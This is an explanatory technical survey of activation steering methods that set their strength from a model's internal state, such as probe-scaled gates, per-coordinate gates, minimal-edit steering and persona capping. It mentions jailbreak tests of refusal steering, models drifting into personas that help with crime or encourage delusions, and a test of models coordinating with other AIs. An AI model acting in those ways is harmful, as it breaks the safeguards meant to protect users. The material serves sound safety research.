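# Activation steering that sets its own strength from the model's internal state

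## Steering vectors and the problem of choosing a strength

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Unlike the older methods of further training and rewriting the prompt, it changes neither the model's weights nor its input. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal state that is associated with a behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, and shifts the activations along that direction as the model runs. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) list reversibility among the technique's advantages, since removing the shift restores the original model.

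Anyone using a steering vector has to choose how strongly to apply it. Nearly all existing methods use one fixed strength for every input, according to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026). A newer family of methods instead computes the strength from the model's internal state, so that a request for bomb-making instructions might get strong steering and an arithmetic problem might get none.

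### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token after another. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the activation or hidden state, written h. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that turns up in many steering experiments, h has 4,096 entries. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this case. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes two corrections and adds them on:

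h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (at the next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a vector added at layer 13 is still there at layer 32, along with whatever later layers added in response. At the end, the model rescales the total to a standard size and turns it into a probability for every possible next token.

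Steering by adding a vector relies on the working assumption that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Ostermann and colleagues point out that steering can work without the hypothesis holding everywhere, as long as there is enough approximate linear structure for the added vector to have a predictable effect.

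The most common recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Take a set of examples that show the behaviour and a set that do not, record the activation at one layer for each example, average each set, and subtract:

v = mean of h with the behaviour − mean of h without it

The result v is the steering vector. According to Ostermann and colleagues, early work used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and a successor called Contrastive Activation Addition averaged over many pairs to get a steadier vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, so the choice of sets matters. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a refusal vector by running 720 malicious prompts through a model and sorting them by whether the model refused or complied. They trimmed the refused set to the size of the other, then subtracted the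 average activations at the last token of each prompt. Because every prompt in both sets was malicious, the vector represents the difference between refusing and complying, not between harmful and harmless prompts, and it should push a model towards refusal whatever the question.

The simplest way to use the vector is to add it everywhere at the same strength:

h ← h + αv

This is always-on steering, and α is its strength. Activations differ in length across layers and models, so an α that is negligible in one place can be overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the push as a fraction of the current activation's length. The scale of α also depends on which tokens receive the push. In the experiments of *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest factor used on a LLaMA model was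 80 for a push on the last prompt token alone, and 3 for a push on every token of the prompt and answer.

### What a single strength costs

Suppose the units are sorted out. There is still a reason to doubt that any one α will do, and Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give it a mathematical form. They measure general performance by cross-entropy, the average penalty a model pays for its next-token predictions, and show that for small α the penalty rises as

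ΔCE(α) ≈ cα², with c ≥ 0

The harm to the model's performance on ordinary text has no linear term in α, so a push in either direction makes the model worse. A small push does little harm, and doubling it does about four times as much. At extreme strengths, the vector far outweighs everything else in the residual stream, the final rescaling leaves only its direction, and the model's predictions stop depending on the prompt. The proof of this quadratic law uses a toy model that has learned its training data perfectly, but experiments on real transformers, using a million tokens of web text, showed the same U-shaped curve around zero.

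Another of their results is more directly relevant to choosing α. As α increases, the probability of a typical token related to the target concept rises, peaks and then falls, and the α at which it peaks depends on the context. So even among inputs that need steering, the right strength varies.

The most direct demonstration comes from Sheng and colleagues, who kept their refusal vector always on to compare it with their own method, which learns when to steer. They tested it on three open models against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. They also tested it on harmless prompts: 100 school word problems from GSM8K, 100 competition problems from MATH, safe questions from XSTest that sound dangerous ("How to kill a python process?"), and general requests from AlpacaEval. The table gives each percentage without steering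 and then with the vector always on.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused | GSM8K correct | MATH correct | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 100 | 81 → 65 | 45 → 37 | 92.4 → 4.0 | 50 → 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 100 | 96 → 1 | 67 → 2 | 97.2 → 71.6 | 50 → 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 24.7 → 99.4 | 79 → 0 | 44 → 0 | 82.0 → 6.0 | 50 → 3.5 |

This is a nearly perfect defence against jailbreaks, but two of the three models can no longer do school arithmetic. Llama still solves most of the word problems but declines nearly every XSTest question. Qwen gets only one word problem in a hundred right, though it still answers most of XSTest. The XSTest judge counted any direct attempt as an answer, accurate or not, so steering may be degrading Qwen's answers more than it is causing refusals.

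Each row of that table reflects a single strength, so the table alone is not a fair basis for the whole case. A smaller constant might produce somewhat fewer refusals and do much less damage. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched systematically for such constants across four models, seven behaviours and both steering directions, which made 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the most effective strength that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a set limit. With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice in 32 cases was not to steer. That count partly reflects statistical caution, since Raj required the lower confidence bound to stay within the limit. The smallest steering strength tested was also half the standard vector, so a few of the 32 cases might have tolerated a weaker one. With a limit of three points, 55 cases allowed some steering, but accuracy on GSM8K,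 which was not among the three benchmarks, still fell by 10.24 points on average. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is better evidence than any single case. Careful tuning makes always-on steering much less destructive than the table suggests, but does not eliminate the damage.

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) offers a token-level explanation for why a steering vector for refusal or flattery can also harm responses to harmless inputs. On this account, steering moves the activations of every steered token away from the kind that occurred in training, even though many of those tokens already fit the target behaviour and gain almost nothing. The displacement builds up over a long answer until the text is no longer fluent.

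### Letting the activation set the strength

The obvious repair is to multiply the push by something that depends on h:

h ← h + α g(h) v

The function g is the gate. If g(h) equals 1 for every activation, this is always-on steering, and if g(h) is 0, the model runs unchanged. A designer has to choose what to read from the activation, how to turn that reading into a strength, and what edit to make.

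The reading is a single number extracted from h. It can be a projection, which multiplies h entry by entry with a direction u of length one and adds up the products. This measures how far the activation lies along u and takes very little compute. The reading can also come from a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as harmfulness. A typical probe is linear. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of h, adds a constant, and squashes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Both methods need calibration data, which are examples of inputs that do and do not call for the push.

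The rule turns the reading into a strength. The simplest rule is an on-off gate, which applies the full push when the reading is on one side of a threshold fixed in advance and no push when it is on the other. Conditional activation steering uses this kind of gate. Eshraghi and colleagues write the formula with a switch m that is either 0 or 1, and treat which tokens to push and how hard to push them as separate questions. A graded gate combines the two questions, because its output varies continuously with the reading.

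Methods usually add v to the activation, though some rotate the activation towards a target angle and keep its length unchanged. The direction used for the edit can differ from the one used for the reading. For example, a gate can measure how harmful a request looks and then push towards refusal, and the harmfulness and refusal directions may be quite different in the residual stream.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false trigger is an intervention on an input that did not need one, such as a maths problem that happens to score high on harmfulness. A missed trigger is a failure to intervene, or to intervene strongly enough, on an input that did need it. The always-on vector in the table had almost no missed triggers on jailbreaks, but it had a false trigger on every harmless question. A gate is worth having if it reduces false triggers without adding many missed ones, which depends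 on how well the reading separates inputs that need intervention from those that don't.

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Let u be a harm direction, and let three tokens have readings of 1, 4.5 and 8 along it. The threshold is 5, and readings above it count as harmful. The full push is 6 units straight away from harm, so α = 6 and v = −u. Always-on steering ignores the threshold and gives all three tokens the full push:

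| Reading before | Push | Reading after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −5 |
| 4.5 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |

Steering moves the token at 8 to 2, well below the threshold, as intended. The other two tokens were already below the threshold, so 12 of the 18 units of displacement went to tokens that did not need it. The token at 4.5 is less clear-cut, since a small error in its reading would put it above the threshold.

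### Timers, coin flips and other near relations

Not everything that goes by the name of adaptive steering has a gate in this sense. The strength has to depend on the current activations. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, noticed that a constant push could make a model repeat one word over and over, and proposed what the paper calls an adaptive approach:

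αₜ = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here t is the number of tokens generated so far, and ω and k set how fast the push fades. The formula doesn't depend on h, so at the tenth token a bomb recipe and a cake recipe get exactly the same push. The method may be useful, but it falls outside the family because its strength varies only with the token count.

Steering on a timer can be very useful. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steer only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and preserved more of the model's general ability. On one model they also compared it with policies that adjust to the input, including one in which a probe's score on the current activation sets the strength. Some of the other policies gave stronger control in several settings, but none consistently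 beat brief steering on control and capability together. Comparing a gate only with always-on steering can therefore overstate the gate's advantage, because some of the preserved ability may come simply from steering less often, which a timer can do without reading the model's state.

Eshraghi and colleagues include in their comparisons an earlier method that decides at random whether to push each token. This limits the number of pushes but takes no account of whether a token needs one. Zhu and Zhu describe a method called Dynamic Activation Composition, which is closer to a gate as defined above. At each step it makes a trial push, measures how much the next-token probabilities change, and uses the size of the change, up to a cap, as the strength. The strength therefore responds to the input, but the method works from the model's output and needs extra passes through the network, whereas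 a gate needs only the activation that the model has already computed.

Taken literally, the requirement would also include the relative strength in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, because its formula uses the length of h. But it should not count, because it applies the same fraction of that length to every input and does not distinguish tokens that need steering from those that don't.

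## Gates that scale the push by a probe's estimate

A simple way to build a graded gate is to train a probe for the unwanted behaviour and use its score as the steering strength. A token that scores 0.9 for toxicity gets 90% of the push, and one that scores 0.02 gets 2%. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a method called DSAS. Its probe controls only how much to steer, so the edit can come from almost any existing steering method.

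The probe can also detect the wanted behaviour, as in ACT, the probe-based policy that Zhu and Zhu compared with brief steering. ACT's push grows as the probe's score falls.

### Fitting the probe

DSAS starts from three sets of sentences. The source set shows the behaviour to remove, the target set shows the behaviour to move towards, and the control set contains text that steering should leave alone. The toxicity experiment used 32 toxic sentences as the source, 32 non-toxic ones as the target and another 32 non-toxic ones as controls, all from the public dataset RealToxicityPrompts. The source and target sets determine the edit, and the source and control sets train the probe.

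With toxicity, the target and control sets are interchangeable, because ordinary clean text is both the goal and the text to protect. The difference between them matters when the target is narrow. In one demonstration, the researchers used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content and steered a model away from them and towards refusing. The source set had 32 sentences about bananas and the target set had 32 refusals. The control sentences copied the structure of the banana sentences but changed the subject, so "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" became a sentence about the domestic cat.

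With matched controls, the main difference left for the probe to learn is the topic. If it had instead learned to tell banana sentences from refusals, it could have succeeded just by detecting the wording of a refusal. A sentence about cats has no such wording, so the probe might have classified it as a banana sentence and triggered a push towards refusing.

Nobody has labelled which tokens make each training sentence toxic, and a toxic sentence may begin innocently. DSAS therefore averages the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, separately at each layer, and labels the average 1 for source or 0 for control. That gives only 64 examples per layer, each with more than a thousand entries. With so few examples, a linear probe can separate the two sets perfectly by latching onto an accidental pattern. As a precaution, DSAS first uses principal component analysis to reduce each average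 to five numbers, which measure its position along the five directions in which the averages vary most. It then fits one logistic probe per layer:

p(h) = sigmoid(θ · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

After training, the five directions fold into the weights θ, so the running model computes one weighted sum per token and layer. Reducing the data to five components mattered less than expected. In cross-validation on the toxicity sentences, one component was too few, but five components, many components and no reduction gave similar accuracy. The clearest benefit of the reduction was that training ran 40 to 57 times faster. The gate slowed text generation by about 2 to 6% compared with always-on steering.

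The last step blends the original activation with the steered one:

h ← (1 − p(h)) h + p(h) T(h)

Here T is the chosen edit at full strength. If T adds a vector, so that T(h) = h + αv, the formula becomes h + α p(h) v, and the probe's score p(h) is the gate g(h). The blended form also works for edits that rescale the activation.

### From sentence averages to single tokens

The probe is trained on averages but scores individual tokens, so its token scores may not be accurate. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested this on 2,000 online comments in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within a toxic comment, the gate gave a marked token a higher strength than an unmarked one 70 to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate therefore tends to steer more strongly on toxic words, but many harmless words still get a higher strength than some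 toxic ones in the same comment.

The researchers also tested whether the scores behave like probabilities. On 600 comments not used to train the probes, the predicted and actual frequencies of toxicity differed by 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points on average. That is good calibration, but the test used whole-comment averages, whereas DSAS sets its strength from single-token scores.

Averaging also affects the size of the push. Toxic sentences contain plenty of ordinary words, which pull their average towards that of clean sentences. A push that covers the distance between the two averages may be too short for a strongly toxic token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, tokens that scored above 0.75 and tokens that scored below 0.25 were on average 2.84 times as far apart as the source and target averages. The researchers use this to justify an overall strength of about 2, although the theory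 behind some of their edits suggests 1. That ratio of 2.84 is probably too high, because the comparison uses only tokens to which the probe gave extreme scores.

### The three tokens again

In the earlier example, the threshold was 5 and the full push was 6 units away from harm. A sigmoid centred on the threshold sets the strength to sigmoid(reading − 5):

| Reading before | Gate | Push | Reading after |
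|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4.5 | 0.378 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.953 | 5.7 | 2.3 |

The token with a reading of 8 gets nearly the whole push. The two tokens below the threshold move by a total of 2.4 units, compared with 12 under always-on steering. An on-off gate would not move them at all, but its push on the middle token would jump from 0 to 6 if that token's reading rose from 4.5 to 5.1. The sigmoid's push would rise only from 2.3 to 3.1.

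A sigmoid never reaches zero, so every token gets some push. Even a token with a reading of −5, ten units below the threshold, gets a push of about 0.0003. That is negligible, but the 0.1 given to the first token may not be, because the toxicity experiments placed a gate at every layer. In a model with 28 layers, pushes of 0.1 would add up to about 3 units if they all pointed the same way and no gate reacted to the earlier pushes. DSAS can switch off a layer whose probe is inaccurate, but the remaining layers still push every token a little.

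The push also depends on the sigmoid's slope. The table uses a slope of one, whereas a real probe learns its slope from the training data. Doubling the slope cuts the middle token's push from 2.3 to 1.6 and the first token's to 0.002. At very steep slopes, the sigmoid becomes an on-off gate. Logistic regression tends to learn steep slopes when it can separate its training examples perfectly, unless something limits the weights. A gate designed to be graded can therefore behave almost like a switch if the calibration examples are few and easy to separate.

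### Training the gate and the edit together

In standard DSAS, the edit and the probe are fitted separately. The end-to-end version trains them jointly, using an edit called LinEAS from Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*. LinEAS gives each coordinate, meaning each entry of h, its own scale ω and shift β:

T(h) = ω ⊙ h + β

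The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. Training adjusts ω and β so that steered source activations have the same distribution of values as target activations. For each coordinate, it sorts the values from the two sets, pairs them by rank and penalises the squared difference within each pair. It fits all layers at once, so the fit at an early layer includes the effects of that layer's edit on later ones. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the poor generalisation of earlier methods to fitting each layer as if the others would stay unchanged.

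End-to-end DSAS adds a gate to this edit and learns θ, b, ω and β together:

h ← h + α f(θ · h + b) (ω ⊙ h + β − h)

The gate is trained without labels showing which sentences are toxic. If the only penalty were for failing to move source sentences towards the target, the gate would settle near 1 for every sentence, because nothing would discourage unnecessary steering. Training therefore includes a second penalty, the squared change that steering causes in the average activations of the control sentences. The gate has to open for source sentences to reduce the first penalty and close for control sentences to reduce the second. A weight γ sets the balance between the two. It was 1 in the main experiments, and at 50 it protected the control sentences so strongly that steering had little effect on toxicity.

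The gate no longer has to output a probability, so f need not be a sigmoid. It can instead be a ReLU, max(0, z), which is exactly zero for any negative input. A ReLU gate can therefore leave a harmless token unchanged, while a sigmoid gate always applies at least a small push. A ReLU also has no upper limit, so a very high reading can produce more than the full push.

### Gates that read steered activations

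Standard DSAS fits its probes on the activations of the unsteered model. Once steering is on, a probe at layer 10 reads activations that the gates at layers 1 to 9 have already changed.

Suppose two successive layers use the sigmoid from the table and read the same direction, and nothing else changes the activation between them. The first gate moves the token at 8 down to 2.3. The second gate then reads 2.3 and pushes by only 0.4, whereas it would have pushed by 5.7 if the token were still at 8. This feedback could be useful, since a token that has already moved far enough needs little further push. However, the second probe was trained only on unsteered activations. Steering may produce activations that resemble neither toxic nor clean text, and the probe's scores on those are extrapolations.

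Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that the mismatch matters little in practice. The end-to-end version avoids it by training its gates on steered activations, yet standard DSAS performs about as well. If reading steered activations did serious damage, the end-to-end version should perform clearly better.

The argument is reasonable but indirect, because the two versions also differ in how they fit the edit and what they optimise. The results also vary by model. On Gemma 2 2B, the end-to-end version beat standard DSAS with both kinds of gate, so by the same reasoning the mismatch may have hurt performance there. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the end-to-end version matched standard DSAS with a ReLU gate but not with a sigmoid. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the sigmoid version did no better than always-on LinEAS, and the ReLU version matched standard DSAS only at mild strengths. The researchers attribute this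 variation partly to a limited search over training settings.

A cleaner test would keep the edit fixed and refit the probes one layer at a time, with the gates in earlier layers already running. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a previous steering method that fits its edits in this order. For now, the best evidence that the mismatch is tolerable is that DSAS generally improves on always-on steering despite it.

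### Choosing coordinates as well as tokens

DSAS multiplies the whole edit by one number, so a token that triggers the gate has all its coordinates pushed. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, argue that this is more than the task requires. Gemma 3 4B, one of the two models they tested, has 2,560 coordinates per activation. Many of them carry little information about toxicity, and others may already have values typical of clean text. GAPS keeps a token-level gate g, which can be DSAS or an on-off gate, and adds two on-off gates for every coordinate:

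h ← h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

The separability gate, m_sep, picks out the coordinates that distinguish source from target examples. GAPS computes it once, before the model runs. For each coordinate d, it estimates the probability that a random source example has a higher value than a random target example, a quantity known as the AUROC. A value of ½ means that the coordinate carries no information. With n_s source and n_t target examples, chance alone makes the estimate vary around ½ with a standard deviation of

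σ₀ = √[(n_s + n_t + 1) / (12 n_s n_t)]

The gate keeps coordinate d only if |AUROC_d − ½| > 7σ₀. It counts deviations in both directions because toxicity can lower a coordinate as well as raise it. The experiments on removing concepts such as "baby" or "football" used 700 examples of each kind, so the gate keeps coordinates whose AUROC lies outside roughly 0.39 to 0.61. The toxicity experiments used 5,000 of each, which narrows the excluded range to 0.46 to 0.54.

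This rule needs far more data than DSAS does. With 32 examples on each side, 7σ₀ is 0.51, but an AUROC can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.5. The gate would therefore reject every coordinate, even one that separated the two sets perfectly, and leave the model unsteered. A multiplier of about 5 is enough to rule out chance across all the coordinates. Fereidouni and colleagues chose 7 after trying values from 5 to 9 on one toxicity task.

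Because v is the difference between the source and target averages, a coordinate where those averages barely differ would get only a small push even without the separability gate. The gate probably helps most with coordinates that vary widely, where a large difference in averages can be due to sampling chance.

The posterior gate, m_post, runs at every token and checks whether a coordinate currently looks more like the source or the target. GAPS summarises the calibration values of each coordinate with two bell curves, one for each set, and applies Bayes' theorem:

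P(source | h_d) = 𝒩(h_d; μ_s, σ_s²) / [𝒩(h_d; μ_s, σ_s²) + 𝒩(h_d; μ_t, σ_t²)]

Here 𝒩 is the height of the bell curve with the given mean and variance. The gate applies the push if the probability is above ½. Suppose a coordinate averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on clean text, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The curves cross at 1, so GAPS pushes the coordinate when its value is 1.3 but not when it is 0.4.

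When the spreads are unequal, the gate can push a coordinate away from both averages. If the toxic values have a standard deviation of 2 and the clean values keep theirs of 1, the toxic curve is higher above about 1.2 and also below about −2.6. A coordinate at −3 then counts as toxic, and the push makes it even more negative because it runs from the toxic average towards the clean one. Only about 1% of toxic values would fall below −2.6, so the flaw may seldom matter for any one coordinate, but the gate makes this decision for thousands of coordinates at every token.

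The formula also assumes that source and target are equally likely before the coordinate is known. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a lower starting probability of toxicity where most text is harmless. In the equal-spread example, a starting probability of 1% would raise the threshold from 1 to 3.3, and only about one toxic value in ten would still trigger the push. A single coordinate is weak evidence, so GAPS depends on the token-level gate to detect whether the text is toxic.

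A simpler range gate acts whenever a coordinate lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its source average. In the equal-spread example, that range runs from −0.5 to 4.5 and includes the average for clean text. The posterior gate did better than the range gate in all eight combinations of model, token-level gate and task, and it accounted for most of the improvement over using the token-level gate alone.

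### A gate built from sparse features

A probe reduces the activation to one score, and it can be hard to tell what the score is based on. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) instead computes its gate from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 32,768. Researchers can often match individual features to recognisable concepts or behaviours.

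Dr. No aims to make models abstain when they lack the evidence to answer. Most experiments used LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which takes both images and text. The researchers started with 5,000 answerable questions about images and made 20,000 unanswerable variants, for example by swapping the image or asking about an object that was not there. They kept the examples on which the model behaved correctly, then looked for features that were more active when it abstained and features that were more active when it committed to an answer. The steering vector adds the directions of the top three abstention features and subtracts those of the top three commitment features.

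The gate's reading, u, is the average activity of the abstention features at the last token of the prompt. A sigmoid turns it into a strength:

g = sigmoid((u − τ) / T)

The threshold τ is halfway between the average readings on abstention examples and answered ones, and T is a quarter of the distance between those averages. An average abstention example therefore sits 2T above the threshold and gets sigmoid(2), or 88%, of the push, while an average answered one gets 12%.

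A designer can also set a minimum strength, g_min, which keeps part of the push on for every input:

g′ = g_min + (1 − g_min) g

A minimum of 0.2 would raise the two typical strengths from 12% and 88% to about 30% and 90%. With a minimum of zero, the formula never quite switches steering off, although Hasanov and colleagues describe this setting as doing so completely when there is little sign of abstention. Feature activity cannot be negative, so the lowest possible reading is 0, where the sigmoid is still positive. At layer 24, the strongest abstention feature averaged 19.87 on abstention examples and 4.53 on answered ones. A gate based on this feature alone could never fall below about 4%.

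Dr. No computes its gate once per input and applies the same strength to every token of the prompt, including the image tokens. It doesn't steer generated tokens, so the gate cannot respond to anything in the answer. Some of the ability it preserves may come from stopping the steering early, as with the brief steering that Zhu and Zhu tested.

Dr. No also differs from DSAS, which reduces the property that its probe detects. When Dr. No detects signs of abstention, it pushes the model further towards abstaining. If an unanswerable question does not activate the abstention features, the model gets its weakest push when it is most likely to guess. The features were least reliable on questions whose correct answer was missing from the options, and there Dr. No did worse than several methods that reject answers based on the model's uncertainty.

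On UNK-VQA, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, Dr. No raised LLaVA's accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered it on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. It is unclear how much the gate contributed, because the published ablations changed the features and the steering direction but never removed only the gate. The only evidence for the gate comes from tuning on validation data, which included gated and ungated versions. Every configuration selected for the main experiments used the gate.

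## Gates that correct only the distance from a target

A probe's score estimates how likely a token is to show the unwanted behaviour, not how far its activation has to move. In the earlier example, the sigmoid gate lowered a token's reading from 8 to 2.3, although any reading up to 5 counted as harmless. Another family of designs sets a target for the reading and moves the activation just far enough to reach it.

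### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, worked out the geometry for a method called MERA, which aims to reduce a model's mistakes on tasks such as spam detection and multiple-choice questions. Its probe predicts the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. MERA looks for the shortest change δ that brings the predicted error down to a target τ:

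minimise ‖δ‖² subject to w · (h + δ) ≤ τ

Here w holds the probe's weights, so w · h is the predicted error before steering. If that is already at or below τ, the shortest change is no change. Otherwise, δ has to lower the prediction by w · h − τ. Any part of δ at right angles to w would add length without affecting the prediction, so the best δ points straight against w. A step of −s w lowers the prediction by s‖w‖², which settles the size of s:

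δ = −[max(0, w · h − τ) / ‖w‖²] w

The case-by-case version of this formula in the MERA paper is the one to implement. The compact version printed after it has the sign reversed, so it would raise the predicted error of good tokens and leave bad tokens unchanged.

MERA's steering strength is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly, like the ReLU gate in end-to-end DSAS. DSAS has to learn the slope, whereas MERA derives it from the geometry and moves every steered token exactly to the target.

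When the probe ends in a sigmoid, the same reasoning applies to the log-odds, and the condition becomes w · h ≤ ln(τ / (1 − τ)). Suppose that in the running example the log-odds of harm equal the reading minus 5. A target probability of 0.5 then corresponds to a reading of 5, and a target of 0.1 to a reading of 2.8:

| Reading before | Push for target 0.5 | Push for target 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
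| 4.5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 5.2 |

With the first target, only the harmful token moves, for a total displacement of 3 units, compared with about 8 for the sigmoid gate and 18 for always-on steering. That token stops on the boundary, though, so a small error in the probe could leave it on the wrong side. The stricter target adds a margin of safety but also moves the middle token.

### Choosing the target, or declining to steer

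MERA chooses τ by trial. It runs the steered model on labelled calibration questions at ten candidate targets and keeps the one that improves accuracy most, provided the improvement is larger than

b = √[ln(2K/δ₀) / (2N)]

where K is the number of candidates, N the number of calibration questions and δ₀ the accepted risk of being fooled by chance. If no candidate passes, MERA leaves the model unsteered for the whole task. This step also covers a weakness of gates that read steered activations. MERA intervenes at every layer with probes trained on the unsteered model, but it judges each target by the accuracy that results when all the edits run together.

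With ten candidates and a 1% risk, the test requires a gain of 8.7 percentage points on 500 calibration questions, and a gain of two points would need about 9,500 questions to pass. The formula is for a quantity between 0 and 1, but the change in accuracy on one question can be −1, 0 or 1, so the same inequality gives a margin twice as wide. The guarantee also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.

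Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on three small models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 3 billion parameters), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used five tasks and two ways of reading off the answer, which gave 60 results. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so 0.5 means steering closed half the gap to perfect accuracy. MERA scored above zero in 24 cases, exactly zero in 34 and −0.01 in two. Its best results were on spam detection, where it reached 0.87. On two sets of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, it helped in only three of 24 cases.

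Always-on steering along the same probe's weights brought almost no improvement in most cases, but it used the weights unscaled, without searching for a good strength. MERA's lead over it therefore reflects better scaling as well as selective steering. When one label is much more common than the other, a model can also gain accuracy simply by giving the common answer more often. Hedström and colleagues suggest calibrating on a more balanced measure in future.

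A later comparison casts some doubt on the promise of steering that doesn't degrade performance. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested MERA on six models and seven datasets, and MERA lowered accuracy in seven of the 42 combinations. Its worst score was −0.83, on a test of whether a model would coordinate with other AIs. A calibration step that worked as intended should rarely allow such a result.

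Their own method, IDS, reverses MERA's objective by making the largest push that keeps the activation within the range typical of the wanted behaviour. IDS first compresses activations with principal component analysis, then measures distance from the target examples, adjusting for their spread, and sets the limit at the distance that contains 95% of them. In one dimension, if acceptable readings ran from −2 to 4, IDS would move every token to −2, including a token at 1 that MERA would leave unchanged. This gives stronger control but also alters harmless inputs. IDS had a higher average score than MERA on five of the six models, though it too lowered accuracy in seven combinations.

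MERA also assumes that steering along a probe's weights can correct the errors the probe predicts. A probe may detect that an answer will be wrong without its weights pointing towards anything that would make it right. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found this pattern on medical questions. Its probe put the chance of a correct answer below one half at more than 93% of intermediate tokens, so a gate with that threshold would have steered almost everywhere. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduced this to 61%, and accuracy on 300 questions rose by only 1.3 points (four questions). MERA's weak results on exam questions are consistent with this, since steering may correct how a model chooses between two labels more easily than it supplies missing knowledge.

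Toxicity is a more natural target for steering than factual error. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues have since adapted MERA to target toxicity, but the adapted method generally performs worse than DSAS.

### A floor under the Assistant persona

The same geometry can keep a reading from falling too low as well as from rising too high. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in character. Companies train these models to speak as a helpful assistant, but the models can still play other characters, some of which will help with a crime or encourage a delusion.

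To find a direction for this, the researchers had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions per role. Another model checked which answers were fully in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model behaving normally minus the average across fully played roles, computed separately at each layer. Evaluators and consultants lie towards one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other.

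Steering along the axis changed behaviour in the expected way. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its usual answer was that Alibaba had developed it. Steering it away from the Assistant end of the axis changed the answer to one in which it was born in São Paulo.

Models also move along the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. So a model's position depends more on what the user has just asked than on its previous position.

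Activation capping stops the drift by setting a minimum value τ for the projection onto the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If the projection is 14 and τ is 10, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3 and the formula adds 3v, which raises the projection to 10. Despite its name, the method sets a floor on the projection. The edit is the same as MERA's smallest edit, except that the inequality is reversed and the direction comes from a difference in means instead of an error probe.

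Lu and colleagues set the floor from the projections of 912,000 recorded responses, which included both normal answers and role-play. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the average projection of normal Assistant responses. If those responses are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the floor, so capping makes small corrections to much ordinary text as well as large ones to text that is far out of character. A floor fitted on one body of text may be wrong for another, for example in a different language.

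Capping had to cover more than one layer. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, with a separate axis for each layer.

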